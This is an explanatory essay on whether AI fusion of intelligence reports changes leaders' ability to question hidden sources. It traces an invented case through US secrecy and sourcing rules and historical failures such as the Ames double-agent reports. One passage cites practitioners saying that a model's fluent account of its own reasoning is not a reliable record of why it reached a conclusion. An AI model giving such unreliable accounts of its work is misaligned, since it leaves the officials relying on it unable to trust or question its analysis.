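# Do leaders already see too little of intelligence sources for AI to make a difference?

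## How intelligence reaches a leader, and the dispute about hidden sources

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment, usually about a foreign government or an armed group, that specialists prepare for leaders, meaning the presidents, prime ministers, ministers and other senior officials who must act on it. Leaders read the judgment but seldom the material it is based on. Much of that material comes from secret sources, such as an agent inside a ministry, an intercepted phone call, a satellite image or a tip from another country's service. Agencies protect these sources by telling as few people about them as they can, and they often do not tell leaders.

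The same agencies now use artificial intelligence to sort, merge and summarise what they collect. In 2025 the CIA generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. One view is that leaders stand to lose very little by this, since they never saw the sources anyway. Another is that they never needed to see the sources because they could ask a person who knew, and that AI may leave them without such a person to ask.

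Both views start from the premise that leaders depend on others for nearly everything they know about foreign threats. *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate both gathering information and interpreting it. Collectors are the officers and agencies that run agents, intercept messages and take pictures. Analysts weigh reports from many collectors and write the assessment.

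### From an agent to a president

In an invented case, a scheduler in another country's railway ministry sells information to the CIA. He tells his CIA contact that the army wants a line kept clear for eleven trains of tanks, bound for the border, by the 14th of the month. He heard this over lunch from a colleague in the next office and has not seen the order himself.

The scheduler is the source, and the case officer who meets him is the collector. The case officer knows about as much as anyone in the government ever will: the man's name, the debts that brought him to the CIA, the pause before he said "eleven", and the lunch. People inside the agency have long argued over whether such an officer should also judge the report. In *The Collector's Role in Evaluation*, which the CIA declassified in the 1990s, Pechan called it a "fiction" that collectors have neither the competence nor the duty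 to help evaluate what they send in. Pechan thought the fiction was dangerous because people had begun to believe it.

The case officer's account goes next to a reports officer at headquarters, a job the CIA now calls collection management officer. According to the agency's recruitment notice, *Collection Management Officer* (2019), the officer evaluates what its spying arm collects, passes it on in a form that safeguards sources and methods, and manages a "two-way dialogue" with the people who read it. Those readers can therefore send questions back. In the invented case, the reports officer opens the scheduler's file, finds that seven of his nine earlier reports proved right, and writes a version that other people may read. The officer replaces the name, the ministry and the lunch with a source descriptor, a short account of a source's access, reliability and motives that does not identify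 him. Here the descriptor is "a source with indirect access to rail movement orders, most of whose past reporting has proved accurate", in which the word "indirect" is the only trace of the lunch.

That version reaches an analyst who has two other items on the same subject: a satellite image of flat wagons gathering at a depot, and an intercepted call in which a colonel cancels leave. The analyst doesn't know who the scheduler is, but knows which reports officer to ring. The analyst's draft must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, keep reported information apart from their own assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternative explanations, which here would include a routine exercise. They must also express likelihood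 in words from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and they may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The draft therefore reads: "An attack within two weeks is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests mainly on one human source and on imagery."

Senior analysts and colleagues in other agencies then review the draft and the descriptors, argue over the wording, and check that the sourcing supports the draft's claims. They learn no more about the scheduler than the analyst did. This review is still slow, despite faster tools earlier in the process. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* points out that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sourcing, and for approval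 of the product.

A briefer takes the finished page to the president after, in this case, talking with the analyst at five that morning. The president gets the page, which contains one "likely", one "moderate" and half a line on sources, and a few minutes with the briefer.

Intelligence reaches British ministers through a similar chain. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 British analysts, assessment staff and other officials. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped to commission the study. It found that busy decision-makers trust the checks that others have made and are supposed to take the confidence rating on the final product at face value. One official thought that a report had gone wrong if reading it took any skill. Detail about sourcing and uncertainty is reduced at each stage until only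 one overall expression of uncertainty remains, and the study proposes treating the error rates of AI models in the same way.

### Where AI comes in

Software can enter this chain at almost any point. Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or from a generative system such as a large language model. This definition is broad enough to include the output of a program that only counts the flat wagons in the satellite image.

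AI fusion is narrower. It means using AI to merge reports of several kinds into one picture or a draft assessment. Fusion in this sense is an established military idea, and *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as integrating multiple sources into a comprehensive picture of the operating environment. For the paper, researchers asked the Copilot chatbot about possible uses, and its suggestions for fusion were much like its suggestions for intelligence analysis, including automated reporting and summaries. The overlap makes sense because a system that has combined an agent's report, an image and an intercept needs to do little more to write a paragraph about all three.

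Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, sort such work by who used to do it. Junior staff spotted vehicles in images. Trained analysts found patterns in an enemy's movements or communications. Senior analysts took in a broad range of data and set out probable scenarios, perhaps with recommendations, and this is the level at which the paper considers AI in decisions to go to war. Fusion belongs to the middle and upper levels. In the invented case, the system reads the scheduler's report, the image and the intercepted call and drafts the warning, and the analyst reads that draft instead of weighing three separate reports.

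The issue comes up in debates on military escalation, in which a crisis turns into a war or a small war into a large one, because a leader who doubts a warning can delay a response. A president who reads that an attack is likely within two weeks can mobilise, strike first, or wait a day and ask for more information, though waiting is dangerous if the attack is real. Details about the sources can give a leader specific reasons for doubt, such as that the scheduler only heard about the trains at lunch, or that the colonel cancels leave every spring. Without such details, a leader can still hesitate, but only on instinct. Mistakes are also hard to identify afterwards. If a state strikes first because an AI system read troop movements as preparation for an attack, Müller and colleagues observe, it is close to impossible to show that the reading was wrong, since nobody can know what the troops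 would otherwise have done. There is some evidence that officials are cautious about intelligence produced with AI. When Hughes and colleagues put 16 senior British officials through a simulated crisis, the officials treated AI-enriched intelligence as a good reason to investigate further but not as enough, alone, for high-stakes action. However, the crisis concerned election security rather than a military attack, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them.

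### The continuity argument

Nobody seems to have published the case for "AI changes little" in full. It is a reconstruction from parts, most of which their authors use for other purposes:

1. Leaders see little of the sourcing behind an assessment.
2. What leaders cannot see, they cannot question.
3. AI fusion hides from leaders only what secrecy already hid from them.

So AI changes little in leaders' ability to question what they read.

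Two things support the premise that leaders already see little of intelligence sources. The first is the need-to-know rule, under which a security clearance does not by itself entitle anyone to learn who a source is. The second is that finished documents leave out much of the analysis behind them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who build intelligence programmes around AI, says that the most important steps in an analyst's work, such as the rival hypotheses and the weighing of each source's biases, were never included with the finished document. It calls this a "lost layer of metadata" and says the loss began long before AI, because there was no practical way to record and deliver it all.

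The second premise looks like common sense. A president who has never heard of the lunch cannot ask about the lunch.

The third comes from comparing two mornings. On one, a human analyst merged the scheduler's report with the image and the call; on the other, software did. The president's page is the same on both, including the word "moderate". The merging happened before the detail was dropped, so the president can't notice a difference. Some of the British evidence leans this way. Most participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues agreed that a final product would usually need to tell leaders only that AI had played a part. Their reason was that the analyst remains responsible for judging the model's accuracy and for building its limits into the assessment. A defender of the continuity argument can accept the conclusion, but has to decide whether to accept the reason too, since it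 assumes an analyst who is still in a position to judge the model's accuracy.

One could even argue that AI will leave leaders better off. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief want software to attach to every item its source, the step that led the system to it and the decisions analysts made about it, so that a reader could examine the basis of a judgment as well as the judgment itself. That would be a welcome change, but it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that AI changes little.

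### The removal argument

The opposing case also needs assembling, although one former official comes near to stating it:

1. Leaders question sources through people.
2. Those people know the source, or can reach someone who does.
3. AI fusion displaces them.

So AI changes much.

The official is Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis and before that briefed President George W. Bush. Breaking Defense quotes her from a webinar saying she could not imagine a president asking "Why are you saying this?" and her replying that she did not know, "because the black box just told me so". Her remark plainly relies on the first premise, since the president questions a person and expects that person to have an answer. Her example shows why the removal argument matters, but she rejects the strong form of its third premise. She said she did not believe AI would ever replace human analysts, and gave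 its opacity as the main reason.

The chain itself supports the second premise. The briefer can call the analyst, the analyst can call the reports officer, and the reports officer can send a question to the one person who has met the scheduler. If Pechan was right that collectors have judgments of their own to offer, the answer can draw on more than the text of the report.

"Displaces" in the third premise could mean that software replaces the analyst. It could also mean that the analyst keeps the job and signs the assessment but has not weighed the reports, and so has less to tell the briefer. Or it could mean that the leader puts the question directly to a machine. The Cipher Brief describes chat systems that let customers query the latest judgments on demand, though human analysts supply those judgments. The practitioners who describe these systems oppose letting AI make the judgments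 itself. They write that models can produce reasoning fluently, but a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached its conclusion. They add that analysis made this way sounds authoritative, yet nobody can hold it to account.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, gives a reason to doubt that keeping a human reviewer would be enough. An officer who reviews a colleague's analysis can treat the quality of the reasoning as some guide to the quality of the conclusion. The officer can't do this with a language model, because its prose is coherent and persuasive whether or not the conclusion is sound. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), from the CIA's journal, contrasts generative AI with earlier technology. New sensors and faster computers changed what went into analysis, but people still weighed the evidence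 and reached the conclusions themselves. Generative AI offers hypotheses, summaries and narratives, which used to be the analyst's work.

### Seeing a source and getting an answer about it

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" comes closest in print to stating the whole dispute. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes AI systems whose workings their users cannot inspect, placed inside a national security apparatus that outsiders cannot inspect either. Her main worry is oversight by Congress, the courts, government lawyers and inspectors general. A Lawfare review of her book gives the example of legislators who may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. But Deeks also says that the people making decisions cannot fully understand how those decisions are made, and those people include leaders. A defender of the continuity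 argument would reply that leaders already could not inspect the apparatus, at least where sources are concerned, so adding AI that they cannot inspect makes no difference to them.

Whether it does depends on what a leader could learn from the first one. Suppose the president reads the page about the tanks and asks how the source knows. The briefer doesn't know and says so. The question goes to the analyst, to the reports officer and by secure message to the case officer. The next morning the answer comes back that the source heard it from a colleague, who handles such orders and has no obvious reason to lie. The president still does not know the scheduler's name or where he works, and has seen nothing of the source beyond what was on the page the day before. But the president now knows how the source got the information, which matters most in deciding whether to wait.

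A leader can also see a source and still be unable to get answers about it. A president might read the case officer's full account, including the source's name and debts, and find nobody who could say whether a colleague in the next office was likely to be right about tank trains. Seeing a source means having the facts that identify it. Getting an answer about it requires someone who can say where the claim came from, how far to trust it and what remains unknown, and who will be blamed if the answer is careless. The second premise of the continuity argument treats the two as the same, implying that a leader who cannot see the source cannot question it. The removal argument depends on distinguishing them.

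## Need-to-know, compartments and originator control, and what readers are told instead

American practice has at least four rules that keep sources hidden, though "need-to-know" is often used as shorthand for all of them. Need-to-know proper keeps out officials whose work doesn't require the information. A compartment keeps out anyone whose name is not on a list. Originator control lets the agency that produced a report decide who else may have it. A statute makes one official responsible for protecting sources and methods in general. The continuity argument holds only if at least one of these rules keeps sources from leaders, so it matters whether a president or minister can set them aside.

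Presidents have set most of these rules on official secrets through executive orders, beginning with one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The main order is the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526. Congress has mostly left the rules to presidents. A provision of the U.S. Code (2014) that dates from 1994 requires the president to establish procedures for access to classified information and makes them binding on the executive branch.

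### Need-to-know

The order, which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives helps to enforce, sets three conditions for seeing a classified document. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance, and the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The order defines a need to know as requiring "access to specific classified information" for a lawful and authorised government function. Because the need must be for specific information, it can differ between people with the same clearance. In the invented case of the railway scheduler, an analyst who follows the foreign army needs to know what he reported about the tank trains. An analyst of the same rank and clearance who follows the country's grain harvest doesn't need that report, and neither analyst needs the scheduler's name.

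A government security booklet republished by The Black Vault leaves the decision to share information to whoever holds it, who must confirm the identity, clearance and need of anyone who asks. That gives a reports officer a good deal of discretion. The order instructs agencies to make information as accessible as possible to people who qualify, but officers have some reason to withhold it, because they can lose a clearance or a job for wrongly revealing a source and will seldom hear about it if they wrongly withhold one.

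The need-to-know rule applies to cabinet secretaries, at least on paper, but not to the president. The White House's *Access to Classified Information*, which President Clinton signed in 1995, forbids agencies to give an "employee" access without both eligibility and a need to know, and its definition of an employee excludes the president and vice president. Nobody vets a president, and no officer decides what a president needs to know. The rule does apply to former presidents. Under Executive Order 13526, a former president without a need to know can see classified papers only if the agency that produced them grants a waiver, after finding in writing that access is consistent with national security.

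### Compartments

Someone with the highest clearance and an obvious need can still be outside a compartment because nobody has added them to the list. Executive Order 13526 covers compartments under the general term "special access program", which means a programme with stricter safeguards than usual for secrets at the same level. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies can create one: the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the defense, state, homeland security and energy departments. The Director is responsible for programmes about intelligence sources and methods. Whoever creates a programme must first find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that ordinary rules won't protect it. They must then keep the membership small and review the programme every year.

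The intelligence agencies call their own compartments controlled access programmes. Directive 710, ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), requires special markings on anything that belongs in them, including information derived from a source and the analytical process that produced it. If the CIA put the scheduler's reports into such a programme, an analyst looking at the satellite image of flat wagons might never learn that the agency had a source in the railway ministry.

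Compartments can shut out overseers too. For an extraordinarily sensitive programme, an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone. Compartments can't shut out the White House, because the order requires each official who may create these programmes to brief the National Security Advisor on any or all of them on request. But the Advisor has to ask, and may not know what to ask about. In practice, compartments mostly exclude people in the middle of the chain, such as analysts and deputy secretaries. Analysts have sometimes signed assessments without knowing what lay behind a source they relied on.

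### Originator control

Need-to-know and compartments govern who may see a report. Originator control applies when a recipient wants to pass it on.

By default, an agency may give another agency a classified document created since 28 June 2010 without asking the agency that wrote it, so long as the new readers meet the three conditions. For older documents, it generally has to ask. The ORCON marking restores the older rule for a single report. ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, requires officers to decide on the marking case by case and forbids its use where another marking would do. They may use it, for example, if the report clearly identifies a source whom an adversary could then neutralise, or if a foreign service made the marking a condition of handing the report over.

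A recipient can share an ORCON report within its own organisation, with its headquarters and with officials who directly support the head of its department. To share it further, it must ask the originator, which has three days to review the request and should not usually take more than seven. For urgent matters, such as a military operation or an arrest, the limit is 24 hours. The originator must give written reasons for a refusal, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. If there is an imminent threat to life or to the homeland and the answer can't wait eight hours, an emergency clause in the executive order lets an agency head disclose even ORCON material to people with no clearance. The agency head must then tell the originator promptly.

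The marking also restricts assessments that use an ORCON report. They may go only to people who were entitled to the report, unless the originator agrees to more readers. Suppose the CIA sent the scheduler's report to the White House and the Pentagon but not to the Treasury. The finished paper on the tanks then can't go to the treasury secretary, who might have to plan sanctions, until the CIA consents or the analyst removes the scheduler's information. An analyst who wants a wide readership therefore has a reason to leave out the best evidence. Recipients also need permission before they take operational action based on a marked report, so a general who read about the trains could not redeploy troops in response without it.

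A president can override all this by ordering the agency to release the report, but a cabinet secretary has to go through the appeal. The override is legally just as easy when the report came from another country. However, that country's government may stop sharing its agent's reports if it sees them passed around Washington, and the president can't order it to resume.

### The duty to protect sources and methods

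The National Security Act of 1947 made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure. Since the reforms of 2004, the duty has belonged to the Director of National Intelligence, under section 102A of the Act. Because the duty is set by statute, a president can't revoke it by executive order.

The duty gives the Director a legal basis for making access rules, including much of Directive 710, but it isn't itself an access rule. It also gives agencies a ground for refusing outsiders. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the Supreme Court relied on it to let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments. It would be a poor ground for refusing a president, because the Act is directed at unauthorised disclosure and the president is the highest authority who can authorise disclosure. In *Department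 of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Court traced control over access to national security secrets to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The same section of the Act does, however, encourage agencies to leave sources out of what they write, by telling the Director to issue guidelines for preparing intelligence with the source information removed so that more people can read it.

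British law reaches a similar position through statute. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 requires the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, to ensure that the service discloses information only as far as necessary for its own functions, national security, or the detection or prosecution of crime. The service works under the foreign secretary's authority, and the chief may report to the foreign secretary or the prime minister at any time on any matter. The Act neither entitles ministers to an agent's name nor forbids the chief to give it. A prime minister can't rewrite the Act as an American president can rewrite an executive order, but a chief who answered a prime minister's question about a source could easily defend the answer as necessary for national security.

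None of the four gives an agency a legal ground for keeping a source from a sitting president. The continuity argument's first premise, that leaders see little of the sourcing, still fairly describes what reaches them, but prohibition is not the main reason. Under Directive 710, agencies that restrict a report must separate what it reveals about sources and methods from the substance, and the substance is what they pass on. By the time a president gets the report, somebody has already removed the source, and the president has to ask to learn it. The prohibitions do apply to most other people in the chain, including the analysts and briefers who would have to find the answer.

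### What readers get in place of the source

Two directives from January 2015 set out what American readers should be told instead. Directive 203 contains the analytic standards that governed the draft on the tanks, including the duty to describe sources. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, specifies how to describe them, mainly through numbered citations, source descriptors and source summary statements.

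Analysts cite sources in endnotes, which they must add whenever the text names a source or whenever a judgment, a rival hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. Each endnote gives the agency that published the report, an identifier for finding it, its title, its date and its classification. For a report from a foreign service, the endnote may give only the country. It should cite the most original version fit for analysis, which in the scheduler's case is the reports officer's text, not the case officer's notes.

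An endnote is useful only to a reader who can look up the report it cites. Directive 501 covers sharing within the intelligence agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Information Sharing and Audit Data* summarises it as giving agencies a "responsibility to provide" and their staff a responsibility to discover information that might help their work and then request it. ODNI's guidance under the directive treats finding out that a report exists and asking for its content as separate steps. A steward, the official in charge of the information, decides who receives it, and review boards settle disputes. A president is unlikely to follow the endnote at all, and an analyst at another agency who did could find a record of the scheduler's report but still not be allowed to read it.

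A source descriptor is meant to help readers judge a source, and a citation to help them find it. Under ODNI's Directive 206, the descriptor can also cover the source's expertise, the age of the information and the chance that an adversary planted it, in addition to the source's access, reliability and motives. The descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, and if the text cites the source directly, it should appear at that point.

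The source summary statement covers all the sources together and should set out where they are strong or weak, which matter most to the main judgments, and which support or contradict each other. For the tanks it might read: "This judgment rests mainly on one human source, who was repeating what a colleague told him. Imagery confirms that wagons are gathering but not why. The cancelled leave fits an attack and also fits the spring exercise." From those 37 words, which expose nobody, a president would know roughly how worried to be. Directive 206 makes citations compulsory and requires descriptors where a source's quality bears on a judgment. Summary statements, which would help a hurried leader most, are only "strongly encouraged", so an analyst can leave them out.

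### Where the sourcing rules give way

Under section D.3.c of ODNI's Directive 206, analysts must derive their descriptors of secret sources from the report they are citing, and must note and explain any substantial change. They may write their own descriptors only for public sources, such as newspapers. This is a sensible restriction, since it stops analysts from exaggerating the merits of an agent they have never met. But it also means that later documents repeat the CIA's view of its own agent more or less unchanged. If the collectors have doubts and leave them out of the report, the analyst has to learn of them some other way. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, doubts of this kind failed to reach readers who needed them.

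Section D.4.c lets an analyst drop parts of a citation, such as the report's title, when including them would make the endnote more secret than its page. What remains must still let a reader with the right access find the report. Versions of an assessment for a wider readership should keep their sourcing, but analysts may alter it or, if necessary, remove it. Public versions omit sourcing.

The directive covers only the types of product that agencies nominate and ODNI lists. Under section D.7, an agency can ask for an exemption for a whole type if it expects "mission critical circumstances" to prevent compliance regularly. The request must be in writing and explain what makes the rules unworkable. Spoken answers are also outside the directive, since its definition covers things like assessments, estimates, databases and graphics, so no sourcing standard applies when a briefer tells the president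 that a source is "pretty solid". If an analyst cites a phone call in an assessment, however, the agency must normally keep a record of the call for at least a year.

The exception that matters most in a crisis, in section D.8, lets an agency send out an urgent product without full sourcing if it can't include it in time. The agency must then reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. This is reasonable, because a timely warning with thin sourcing is more useful than a perfect one that arrives late. But in the invented case the warning gives the president two weeks. The agency could comply with the directive and still deliver the complete sourcing two weeks after the tanks had crossed the border, or after the president had struck first to stop them. The exception therefore allows agencies to leave out sourcing just when a leader facing possible war has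 the least time to ask about it.

These limits have hardly changed since 2015. A list of public directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows no revision of Directive 206 after January of that year, only an additional standard, dated December 2024, on citing public and commercially available information. An ODNI official told GovCIO Media & Research, in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, that the new open-source guidance was "the first of several updates". ODNI has made two technical amendments to Directive 203. One strengthened the independence of the ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, and the other required annual training. In mid-2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page still listed Directives 203, 206, 501 and 710, under a notice that the agencies' policies were under review "for compliance with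 Executive direction".

### One report in four versions

The scheduler's report illustrates what these rules preserve and what they lose. Suppose his file also shows that his seven correct earlier reports were about timetables he had drawn up himself, while the two incorrect ones repeated what colleagues had told him.

| Version | What it contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| What the collector knows | His name, ministry and debts; the lunch; the colleague in the next office; the pause before "eleven"; the pattern in his past mistakes | Nothing yet, though the case officer did not hear the colleague speak |
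| The report other agencies receive | "The army wants a line kept clear for eleven trains carrying tanks to the border by the 14th." Descriptor: "a source with indirect access to rail movement orders, most of whose past reporting has proved accurate" | Name, ministry, debts, lunch, colleague and pause; the fact that his second-hand reports were the ones that failed |
| The assessment | "The army is preparing to move tanks to the border by rail, according to a source with indirect access and a mostly accurate record." Endnote: CIA, report number, date, "Secret", ORCON; title omitted | The number of trains, the deadline and the title of the report |
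| The leader's brief | "An attack within two weeks is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests mainly on one human source and on imagery." | The trains, the word "indirect", the source's record and the endnote |

The worst loss comes at the first step. "Most of whose past reporting has proved accurate" is true but misleading, because the new report is second-hand and neither of the source's two previous second-hand reports was accurate. The analyst can't correct the descriptor without knowing this, and Directive 206 requires the analyst to derive it from the report in any case. The name and the ministry had to be removed for secrecy, but this detail was left out for brevity or out of habit. The reports officer could have written "reliable on matters he handles himself, less so when repeating others", and an adversary would have learned almost nothing from it.

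The next step removes less, but it takes away one way to check the claim. Anyone who knows that eleven trains are due can count the wagons at the depot and see whether there are enough. Without the number, the image and the agent's report seem to support each other simply because both involve trains.

The rules protect an assessment's conclusion better than its sourcing. ODNI's Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), requires a sanitised version to match the more secret one in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and words for probability. If the full assessment uses "likely" and "moderate", every version cut down from it must use them too. The word "indirect" may be lost, because sanitised versions should include sourcing but may leave it out. The final reader therefore gets the judgment with its original level of confidence but very little information with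 which to question it.

This complicates the continuity argument, which attributes everything leaders don't see to secrecy. Secrecy required removing only the items in the right-hand column that could lead someone to the scheduler: his name and ministry, the debts, the lunch, the colleague, and perhaps the exact number of trains. The pattern in his mistakes and the word "indirect" were safe to pass on. A leader who asked about either could have had an answer without anyone bending a rule.

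### Between sharing and restriction

How tightly American agencies apply these rules has depended a good deal on what kind of failure they last suffered. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had held separate pieces of information about the plot but had not put them together. It partly blamed the need-to-know system, because that system assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Congress created ODNI the same year. Directive 501, with its responsibility to provide, followed in 2009, and the default on originator consent changed in 2010.

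The commission's remedy was for agencies to write reports in their most shareable form from the start and let readers who needed more detail ask for it. It did not involve showing more people the sources. Directive 710 now requires something close to this. Wider sharing and stricter secrecy therefore both favour reports that leave out the source, and a president would see little of the sourcing under either. With wider sharing, though, more people read the report and can raise doubts about it.

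The attacks of 2001 had given agencies good reason to share intelligence more widely, but each of a series of leaks from 2010 onwards gave them good reason to restrict access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents, and the State Department disconnected its database of cables from the military network Manning had used to reach them. A presidential order in 2011 required agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency files. In 2023 the Pentagon trimmed its distribution lists after Jack Teixeira, a young airman who maintained computer systems, posted secret assessments on the chat service Discord.

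The most recent restriction has had less to do with protecting sources. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, a Reuters report from November 2026, Banco and Landay (2026) write that sharing across the government and with Congress slowed and at times stopped. They cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. During a feud with ODNI in 2025, the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the views of all 18 agencies. One official said the CIA had resumed co-authoring some of them in recent months. Congress briefly stopped receiving reports from ODNI after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Staff of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had accused lawmakers of leaking.

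The agencies dispute part of this. A CIA spokesperson told Banco and Landay that the agency "participates fully" in the President's Daily Brief and the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical trend. The critics themselves say the CIA kept sharing intelligence with the council while its analysts concentrated on their own assessments. But five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran, while the administration was weighing whether to resume strikes. Two former officials and a current one said some analysts now avoid writing anything that conflicts with the White House's views.

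None of the four restrictions explains this slowdown. The CIA did not need a compartment or an ORCON marking to stop co-authoring, and a president could have ended the feud with an instruction. The slowdown still weakens the scrutiny of sources. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Such disagreements are most likely to surface in a joint assessment, because analysts from several agencies have to agree on how far to trust the same agent. Without joint assessments, a leader can consult one agency and never learn that another trusts the agent less. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence who also briefed President George W. Bush, compared the result to a pond of lily pads on which "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

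## What leaders have been told about sources

Secrecy rules are only one reason a leader might see little of the sourcing. Somebody may also have left the source out, by choice, habit or mistake, or the leader may not have asked.

A leader may act without knowing the source because a rule forbids the expert to speak about it, or because nobody thought to ask. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, but they matter differently to the dispute about AI. An expert who is forbidden to speak is no more use to a leader than a machine that can't answer, but a leader who loses an expert nobody thought to ask loses someone who could have answered.

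### Reports from double agents, 1985 to 1994

Aldrich Ames worked in the CIA division that ran agents in the Soviet Union. From 1985 until his arrest in February 1994, he sold agents' names to Moscow, which led to the deaths of at least nine of those agents. The names were also useful to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for deception. It could force a captured agent to keep reporting, or plant a new one who posed as a volunteer, and decide what each told the Americans. Spies call such material "feed". Much of it is true, because a double agent who supplied only falsehoods would soon be discovered.

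After Ames's arrest, Deutch (1995) disclosed in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that some of the most sensitive reporting the CIA's readers received had come from agents the CIA knew or suspected were under Moscow's control, and that the agency had not told those readers. Deutch, who had been CIA director for six months, called this the most troubling finding.

In December, Risen wrote in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that 35 reports had come from known double agents and another 60 from agents the CIA had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. The CIA's investigators had looked at about 900 reports from those years, and some of those from suspect agents did carry warnings. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had said that presidents received 11 of the unmarked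 reports, so the public counts differ.

Risen explains that agency rules allowed officers to circulate a double agent's information if the report clearly stated that the source was questionable. The warning did not have to identify anyone. If it had leaked, Moscow would have learned that its deception had failed, but the rules required the warning anyway. The presidents were therefore entitled to it, but nobody gave it to them.

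It is less clear why officers left the warnings out. One officer, who sent 16 unmarked reports to senior officials, argued that the material was still accurate and valuable, according to Time's *The CIA*. The agency had lost its most important Soviet agents in 1985 and early 1986 without knowing how. In *The CIA*, a newspaper opinion piece from November 1995, Powers suspects that the agency kept the reports coming so the White House would not ask what had happened, but concedes that nobody could prove this in court. On either account, officers were protecting a stream of reports they believed in or the agency's reputation, rather than a source's life.

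A president who did ask might not have learned much. William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, who had run the CIA in succession from 1987, protested in a joint letter when the inspector general proposed to hold them responsible. Cornwell (1995), in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA*, reports their defence that no one had told them suspect material was going to the White House. Some of it went in "blue border" reports, a top-secret series that officers delivered by hand. If the three were telling the truth, the CIA director, whom a president would naturally have asked, didn't know either, and someone would have had to ask the division that ran the agents.

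CIA officers did know, or at least suspected. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the CIA's suspicions to as early as 1986 and concludes that its spying arm "either failed to inform or misinformed" the people who read its reports. This complicates the removal argument, because leaders could have asked someone who knew the sources throughout the Ames years but might not have received a straight answer.

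Leaders' own staff removed some of the warnings about sources. By 1993 the CIA had begun to attach these warnings, and it stated in one report on Russian anti-aircraft weapons that it doubted the source. Air Force officials thought the report would help them defend the F-22 fighter, a $73 billion programme. According to Time, they cut the warning when they summarised the report for an under secretary of defense. The under secretary was Deutch, who had to explain the affair to Congress two years later as CIA director. The CIA had disclosed its doubts to the Defense Department, so secrecy did not cause the omission.

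The practical damage seems to have been small. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, preliminary studies at the State and Defense departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets. Both departments were judging their own past decisions, so they had some reason to conclude this. Risen reports that Deutch judged the effect on weapons programmes to range from negligible to measurable "only on the margin".

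Deutch said that his most urgent task was to regain the trust of the agency's readers. His remedy was an independent Customer Review Process for sensitive reports from human sources, to be managed by the National Intelligence Council, which sat outside the CIA's spying arm. The process was meant to tell readers more "without excessive intrusion into operations", and both the spying arm and its customers accepted it. He also wanted analysts and counterintelligence officers to help check agents from the start of each case. None of this required telling a president who the agents were. Deutch wanted someone besides the collectors to be able to raise questions about a source, which is close to what leaders need according to the removal argument.

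### The President's Daily Brief before the invasion of Iraq

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives a rare look at what a president read before a war. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission to find out why American agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission obtained limited access to articles about those weapons from the President's Daily Brief, the short secret articles a president receives each morning.

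The commissioners found the same faults as in other assessments, "only in a magnified manner". Articles attributed a claim to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one. They often failed to explain, or even signal, the uncertainty behind a judgment. They dismissed evidence against the prevailing view as a cover story or deliberate deception without giving grounds. Some headlines were more alarming than the text. The commissioners also suspected that reading about a subject every morning makes a leader surer of it than the evidence warrants.

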